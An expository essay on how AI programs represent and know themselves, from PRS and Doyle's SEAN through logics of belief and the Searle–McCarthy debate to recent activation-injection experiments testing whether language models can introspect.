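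One of their examples shows what a metalevel plan can do. A fuel system has a tank of oxidizer with two pressure sensors, and the true pressure is 245 pounds per square inch:

1. One of the sensors jams at 170, which sets off a low-pressure alarm.
2. The copy with the procedures asks the copy with the sensors for the tank's pressure, to check whether the alarm is genuine.
3. The copy with the sensors now has two tasks. It has to answer the request, and it also has to find out why the sensors disagree. If it answered immediately, it would take the average of the two readings and report a pressure of 207.
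4. A metalevel plan examines the two tasks and puts the safety check first.
5. The program waits a few seconds in case the disagreement is temporary. It then finds that only one reading is outside the normal limits and concludes that this sensor is faulty.
6. It ignores the faulty sensor and reports 245, and the other copy concludes that the alarm was false.

The program got the right answer by reasoning about its own tasks. However, the metalevel plan did little more than give one type of task priority, which a conventional program with a fixed list of priorities could also have done. Georgeff and Ingrand called the scheme relatively simple. They argued that metalevel plans could also take account of deadlines, costs and benefits, but the shuttle examples did not need this.

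In the simulations, PRS detected and recovered from most of the jet system's possible malfunctions, including leaks, faulty sensors and failed pressure regulators. Georgeff and Ingrand credited this success partly to the program's ability to reason about itself, and also to its ready-made procedures, quick reactions and ability to leave the details of plans until later. They did not run a version without metalevel plans, so the tests do not show how much each feature contributed. They also wrote that the system was not yet reliable enough for real space operations.

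PRS was nevertheless in practical use for longer than SEAN. Ingrand, Georgeff and Rao (1992) reported in *An architecture for real-time reasoning and system control* that researchers had also applied it to a surveillance aircraft, air traffic management and faults in a telecommunications network. Its self-description was simpler than SEAN's. PRS can find a step's purpose from the goal the step serves, but the shuttle examples contain nothing like SEAN's reasons against reasons.

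### Logics that describe an agent from outside

PRS became a model for many later programs known as belief-desire-intention (BDI) systems. At about the same time, researchers developed logics for describing agents of this kind. In the late 1980s, Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque proposed an influential one, whose central idea is a persistent goal. An agent x has the persistent goal p if it meets three conditions:

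GOAL(x, LATER p) ∧ BEL(x, ¬p) ∧ BEFORE(BEL(x, p) ∨ BEL(x, NEVER p), ¬GOAL(x, LATER p))

The agent believes p is not true now and wants it to be true later. It keeps this goal until it believes either that p is true or that p will never be true.

These formulas describe the agent from the outside. BEL(x, p) means that p is true in every situation compatible with what x believes, and x does not need to contain any sentence about its own beliefs. Logics that use such formulas also normally avoid Montague's paradox, because they treat belief as an operator. A simple program that repeats an action until a sensor detects success could satisfy the definition without describing its goal or when to give up. In PRS, by contrast, (goal g) is a statement that the program can test and use in its plans.

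A designer can still use an external logic to state how a program should behave and then try to prove that it does. But the proof may assume abilities that the program lacks. Georgeff and Ingrand objected to Cohen and Levesque's rule for giving up goals on these grounds, because a program rarely has enough information to prove that a goal is impossible. PRS instead tries each applicable plan once and drops the goal if they all fail. It does not automatically repeat a failed plan, because it usually cannot tell whether a second attempt would go better, and it could keep retrying forever. If it has a reason to try again, a metalevel plan can override this default. To do this, the program needs a description of its own goals and failed attempts, which the external logic does not provide.

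## How accurate is a program's knowledge of itself?

PRS and SEAN both act on their descriptions of themselves, so a mistake in the description can lead to a mistaken action. SEAN can read its beliefs, desires and intentions directly from ME, but Doyle argued that it could still be wrong about what they do. Their effects depend on SEAN's procedures, which it can run without understanding them.

Suppose SEAN has a policy of visiting George whenever it is in New York, but the procedure that searches for relevant policies has an error that makes it always miss this one. If someone asks SEAN about its values, it finds the policy in ME and reports it. The report is accurate about the record, but the policy has never affected a decision. SEAN could discover this only by comparing the policy with the records of its deliberations or by analysing the search procedure.

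Philosophers have often held that people have special authority about their own minds, because nobody else can observe those minds directly or correct what people report about them. Doyle did not expect SEAN to have this authority. A program with no information about flaws in its procedures would have no reason to doubt its self-knowledge, but if it represented the possibility of such flaws, it could conclude that it might be wrong. And if the computer displayed its entire state on a bank of lights, an observer who understood the design could learn at least as much about the program as the program itself could.

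### Actions that leave no record

SEAN makes a realization record when it acts on an explicit intention, but not when one primitive acts inside another. Doyle's example is a primitive for moving blocks. Suppose that block A is on block B and that SEAN uses the primitive to move B. The primitive first takes A off B and then moves B, but SEAN records only that it moved B. If someone asks whether it moved A, it has to work out the answer from its beliefs about its own procedures:

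| What SEAN believes about its procedures | What it can conclude |
|---|---|
| It moves blocks only on explicit intentions | It did not move A |
| One primitive can call another to move a block | It may have moved A without recording it |
| The primitive clears the top of a block before moving it, and A was on B | It must have moved A, in order to clear B |

The first conclusion is false because it rests on a false belief. If the primitive also fails to update A's position, SEAN will still believe that A is on B, so a gap in its knowledge of itself will cause an error about the blocks.

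Even a complete record may not contain the answer in the form someone asks for. If SEAN moves a block around a table and back again, ME has a record of each move, but SEAN has to infer that the block ended up where it started.

To draw a conclusion from a missing record, a program needs a premise about what its records cover. In *Some Knowledge Representation and Reasoning Requirements for Self-Awareness*, Schubert (2005) gives the example of a household robot whose owner asks whether anyone phoned. The robot has no memory of a call. It also believes that it hears the phone whenever it is switched on and within earshot, that it remembers such events for at least several days, and that it was within earshot the whole time. It concludes that nobody called.

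A simpler program would answer "no" whenever it failed to find a "yes". Schubert considered this hazardous, because the robot might have been out of earshot. If the premises are explicit, the robot can at least look for the faulty one when its answer is wrong.

### Logics that assume perfect introspection

Some logics of belief rule out such mistakes by definition. Robert Moore's autoepistemic logic, which he developed in the 1980s, describes an ideal reasoner whose beliefs form a set T. If LP means "I believe P", the set meets these conditions:

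- T contains every logical consequence of its members.
- If P is in T, then LP is in T.
- If P is not in T, then ¬LP is in T.

This reasoner is always right about what it does and does not believe. Hector Levesque assumed the same in a logic that can also state that certain sentences are *all* an agent knows.

These logics specify what an ideal agent would believe, but not how a program could compute those beliefs. To add ¬LP, a program would have to establish that P does not follow from what it believes, and for first-order logic no procedure can do this in every case. SEAN can much more easily check whether P's node is *out*, but even if it is, P may still follow from SEAN's beliefs.

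Kurt Konolige's model of belief, also from the 1980s, is closer to a real program. His agent has basic beliefs and a set of inference rules that may be incomplete, and it believes only what it can derive with those rules. It can therefore accept the axioms of arithmetic without believing every theorem that follows from them.

Schubert instead defined belief by a limited computation. His program runs a question-answering procedure called ASK, which always stops within a reasonable time, to find out whether it believes a sentence. If ASK returns "yes", the program concludes that it believes the sentence, and otherwise that it does not. In this sense, most people believe that Copenhagen is north of Rome, though they may have to think for a moment, but do not yet believe that 4,567 is prime. A program built this way can correctly report that it does not know whether a number is prime, then do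 the calculation and correctly report that it now knows.

None of these accounts covers the faulty policy search, because they describe which sentences an agent believes but not what effects those beliefs have. A program could meet every condition for introspection in Moore's logic and still be wrong about how it makes decisions.

### Wanting something and believing that one wants it

A program can also form a false belief about its desires when it infers them from its past behaviour. Suppose SEAN finds that it has worked on the budget first every morning and infers that it has a strong desire to settle the budget. The belief is false if SEAN had no preference and its interpreter simply took the first task on the list.

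The opposite mismatch occurs when an agent sincerely states an intention and does not act on it. Doyle considered an explanation by the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who distinguished opinions from beliefs. An opinion is all-or-nothing agreement with a sentence, while a belief is a matter of degree and is what guides action. Someone may agree with every step of a long argument and announce the decision it leads to. But if each step is slightly uncertain, the person may have too little confidence in the conclusion to act on it.

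Doyle suggested that the beliefs recorded in SEAN correspond to what Dennett calls opinions, and that something derived from SEAN's policies might correspond to what Dennett calls beliefs. If so, SEAN could accurately report what it agrees with and still give a misleading account of what it will do.

### Why a complete copy needs no endless series of copies

A program could try to avoid all these gaps by examining its entire code. It can have a complete description of itself without needing an endless series of descriptions of descriptions. In *Machine Self-Reference*, the computer scientist John Case illustrates this with a robot that has a transparent front and stands before a mirror and a board. The robot sees its whole mechanism in the mirror and copies its program onto the board. Because the copy is outside the robot, the robot does not need to contain a second robot.

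A program without a mirror can get the same result by using one piece of text twice. The following instruction does this in English:

Write the next phrase twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write the next phrase twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

Anyone who follows the instruction writes out all of it, including the quoted part. The quoted phrase contains no further quotation, so the series stops after one step. The function d in Montague's paradox works in much the same way, by putting a formula's own name into the formula. Case compares the method to the way single-celled organisms reproduce.

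The robot's copy is complete, but only at what Case calls a low level. The designer decides what the robot does with it. Like Minsky's Turing machine that prints its own description, the robot has no explanation of what each step is for.

Doyle thought a program could work out this account by analysing its own code. It would first convert the code into a "surface plan", which shows how data and control pass between the parts. It would then compare the surface plan with a library of standard programming techniques to find which ones the programmer had used and why. For the block-moving primitive, the surface plan would show one move followed by another, and the program would then identify the first as preparation for the second. SEAN could then reach the correct conclusion about block A.

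His evidence that this could work came from de Kleer's circuit-analysing program. It rejected any interpretation in which some component had no function, which nearly always left only one interpretation. The rule may be less reliable for a program that changes itself. A step that once prevented an error can remain after later repairs have made it pointless, and an analysis that assumes every step has a purpose would give it a purpose it doesn't have. SEAN could avoid some of this analysis for procedures it wrote itself, because it would have records of how it designed them.

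The same kind of analysis could in principle continue from Lisp to machine code, then to transistors and the physics of semiconductors. Doyle noted that SEAN could change itself as far down as machine code just by thinking, but would need tools to change its circuits. He suggested that a program might interpret this boundary as the difference between mind and body.

### Are "belief" and "goal" the right words?

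McCarthy (1979), in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, argued that describing a program in terms of beliefs is legitimate when the description gives the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and useful when it helps someone understand, predict or repair the machine. Even someone with a complete listing of the program may have reasons to describe it this way, because simulating it from the listing might be a billion times too slow, or its exact state might be impossible to observe. An engineer can often find a fault by working out which false belief would explain the behaviour, and then looking for the part of the program that represents that belief.

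McCarthy also tried to define belief for machines. Let B(s, p) mean that a machine in state s believes the sentence p. For a thermostat, B might link the state that turns on the heating with the sentence "the room is too cold". Since anyone can invent such a link, he wanted general criteria for a good one, given the machine and its surroundings. A good link should assign the beliefs we would expect the machine to have, though they need not be true. By this standard, even thermostats can have beliefs. But McCarthy thought existing machines rarely had beliefs about beliefs, which a program needs to reason about what it does not know.

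McDermott (1976), in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, warned that a programmer who calls a data structure GOAL, or a program's main loop UNDERSTAND, has proved nothing about what it does and may be misled by the name. He advised calling the loop G0034 and seeing whether anyone could still be convinced that it performed some part of understanding. According to *wishful mnemonics* (2023), Melanie Mitchell later used his phrase "wishful mnemonics" for one of several common fallacies about AI.

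McDermott was a reader of Doyle's thesis, and his test is a good one for SEAN. If someone replaced the word INTENTION with G0034 throughout the program, a reader could still see that the interpreter selects these structures, looks for procedures that would bring about what they describe, runs the procedures, and drops a structure when the reasons for it fail. That is a substantial part of what intentions do in people. DESIRE does less well under the same test, because Doyle had no satisfactory account of how a desire leads to an intention.

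Doyle pointed out that programmers call a procedure "careful" if it checks for problems between steps, but the program itself has no such description. He wanted SEAN to be able to classify its own procedures as careful, so that it could choose a careful one when it had less information than usual.

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) argued that no program could have beliefs or understanding merely by running. He imagined himself in a room with Chinese writing, which he cannot read, and English rules for matching some symbols with others. By following the rules, he produces answers as good as a native speaker's, but he understands no Chinese. A computer running the same rules has nothing that he lacks, so it does not understand Chinese either.

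A common reply was that the whole system understands, and the man is only one part of it. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head, and that he would then contain the whole system and still understand nothing. Defenders of the reply can object that Searle assumes the point in dispute, which is whether a system inside the man could understand something the man doesn't.

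Searle also objected to McCarthy's thermostat example. He took it as a basic fact that people have beliefs and thermostats do not, and concluded that any theory implying otherwise is false. McCarthy replied that he had not meant that every machine has beliefs, only those for which talking about beliefs is the best way to express what someone knows about the machine. For instance, a parent might tell a child that holding a candle under the thermostat will fool it about the room's temperature. They were partly answering different questions, since McCarthy was concerned with when it is useful to describe something as having beliefs, and Searle wanted to know what makes something a mind.

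Doyle declined to settle the dispute. He explained that "the program" in his thesis was short for something like "the machine that a Lisp computer becomes when it runs this program text", and suggested that some of the disagreement might come from people using such abbreviations without noticing. His explanation answers the objection that a text cannot have a psychology, but it doesn't answer Searle, because the man in Searle's room is carrying out the program.

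Experimenters can investigate whether the structures SEAN labels DESIRE affect its behaviour in the way it reports, without deciding whether the machine has a mind. This is a factual question even if Searle is right and SEAN therefore has no real desires to describe correctly or incorrectly.

### Can language models detect their own internal states?

Researchers now ask the same kind of question about large language models. These models process text through a series of layers, each of which produces long lists of numbers called activations. Their designers did not build in a store of beliefs and intentions for the models to look up. The models have also learned from human writing how people describe their thoughts, so they can produce a convincing account of their inner states whether or not it is accurate.

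The best-known experiments are by Jack Lindsey at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, a study first released in 2025, changed a model's activations and tested whether its reports changed to match:

1. He recorded the model's activations for a prompt such as "Tell me about bread" and subtracted its average activations for other words. The result is a list of numbers, or vector, that represents the concept of bread.
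2. He told the model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its activations, and would do so in some trials but not others.
3. He added the vector to the activations at one layer and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought.
4. A second model graded the answer. To succeed, the first model had to report an injected thought before it mentioned the concept, and then name the concept correctly.

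The order in step 4 matters because a model that has already written about bread could infer the injection from its own text, without access to its activations.

Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best models in the study, succeeded in about 20% of trials at the most effective injection strength and layer, which was about two-thirds of the way through the model. None of the publicly released models reported an injected thought in 100 trials without one. Models that had not yet been trained as assistants succeeded no more often than they gave false alarms.

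In one failure, the model denied detecting a thought after an injection of "ocean", but added that the ocean remained calm. Lindsey warned that when the model succeeded, it often embellished its answer with details that nobody could check, such as how the thought felt.

Lindsey also tested the model's knowledge of its past intentions. He put an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into the model's previous reply and asked whether the model had meant it. The model usually called the word an accident. When he injected the vector for "bread" into the activations from before the reply, the model more often accepted the word as intended and sometimes made up a reason for it. Injecting the vector after the reply did not have this effect. The equivalent in SEAN would be to insert a false intention into ME before an action. The experiment is good evidence that the model's answer depends on its earlier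 activations, and shows how easily the answer can be wrong.

### Bias, anomalies and thoughts

Lindsey's results might arise simply because an injection makes the model more likely to answer "yes". *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) reports that earlier work found such a shift, and that models detect an injection much more reliably than they identify its content. Lindsey had tested for this shift by injecting the same vectors while asking unrelated questions whose answer was "no". Opus 4.1 did not answer "yes" more often.

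Later researchers designed tests in which a bias towards "yes" would not help. In *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026), the model reads two sentences with injections of different strengths and has to choose the stronger one. The researchers then swap the strengths, which cancels any preference for the first or second sentence. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) has a model identify which of ten positions contains the injection. All three models did better than the 10% expected from guessing. They did poorly when the researchers wrote the concept's name at the position instead of injecting it, so the meaning of the word alone does not explain the result.

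A harder objection to answer is that the models may detect only that something is unusual. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) pointed out that in Lindsey's trials the model's state was unusual exactly when he had injected something. They added trials in which they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a certain concept but did not change its activations. Two open-weight models that had reproduced Lindsey's basic result, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B, often classified these trials as injections. Even when the researchers added "manipulation of the prompt" as a possible answer, the models could not reliably distinguish it from injection.

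This is strong evidence that success in the original test does not require a specific ability to detect changes to activations. It is weaker evidence about Claude, because Singh and colleagues could not test the models Lindsey used. They also acknowledged that a system might monitor its own states without being able to tell where they came from. *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) applies a similar distinction to models that process images. A model succeeds on the paper's main measure only if it reports an injection, names the concept as a thought and does not claim to see it in the picture.

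### Does the model know more than an observer?

Other experiments compare a model's reports about itself with the guesses of an outsider who sees only the model's text or behaviour. Doyle's observer at the bank of lights, by contrast, sees the whole internal state. If the outsider's guesses are equally accurate, the model's accuracy is no evidence that it used internal information.

*In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) describes an apparent success that failed this test. A language model's temperature setting controls how randomly it chooses words. One study had found that a model could correctly report its own temperature after writing a sentence. But a model asked for a "crazy" sentence generally reported a high temperature regardless of the actual setting, and one asked for a factual sentence reported a low one. A different model could guess the temperature equally well from the prompt and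 the sentence.

The results for predicting behaviour are mixed. According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, Binder and colleagues trained one model to predict its own behaviour and a second model to predict the first one's behaviour from the same data. The first model did better, which suggests it had some information the data did not contain. But Song and colleagues found that models' judgements about grammar matched their own internal probabilities no better than those of other models. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) repeated Binder and colleagues' comparison with two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. Training greatly improved their predictions about themselves, but each predicted the other's behaviour just as well after the same training. A model can therefore learn useful facts about itself the same way it learns facts about anything else.

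Singh and colleagues used reflective programming languages to explain why even an advantage over outsiders would not, in their view, prove that a model introspects in the strongest sense. Every language model uses its activations, but introspection in this sense also requires representing facts about them, as a reflective program does with its own data. A simple rule that printed "my activations were altered" whenever certain numbers got too large could reliably detect injections without representing any such facts.

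SEAN meets this requirement by design, since BELIEF(R1) is a statement about the structure R1, and anyone who reads the program can find R1. Researchers can record every activation in a language model, but they would have to discover which activations, if any, play the same role.
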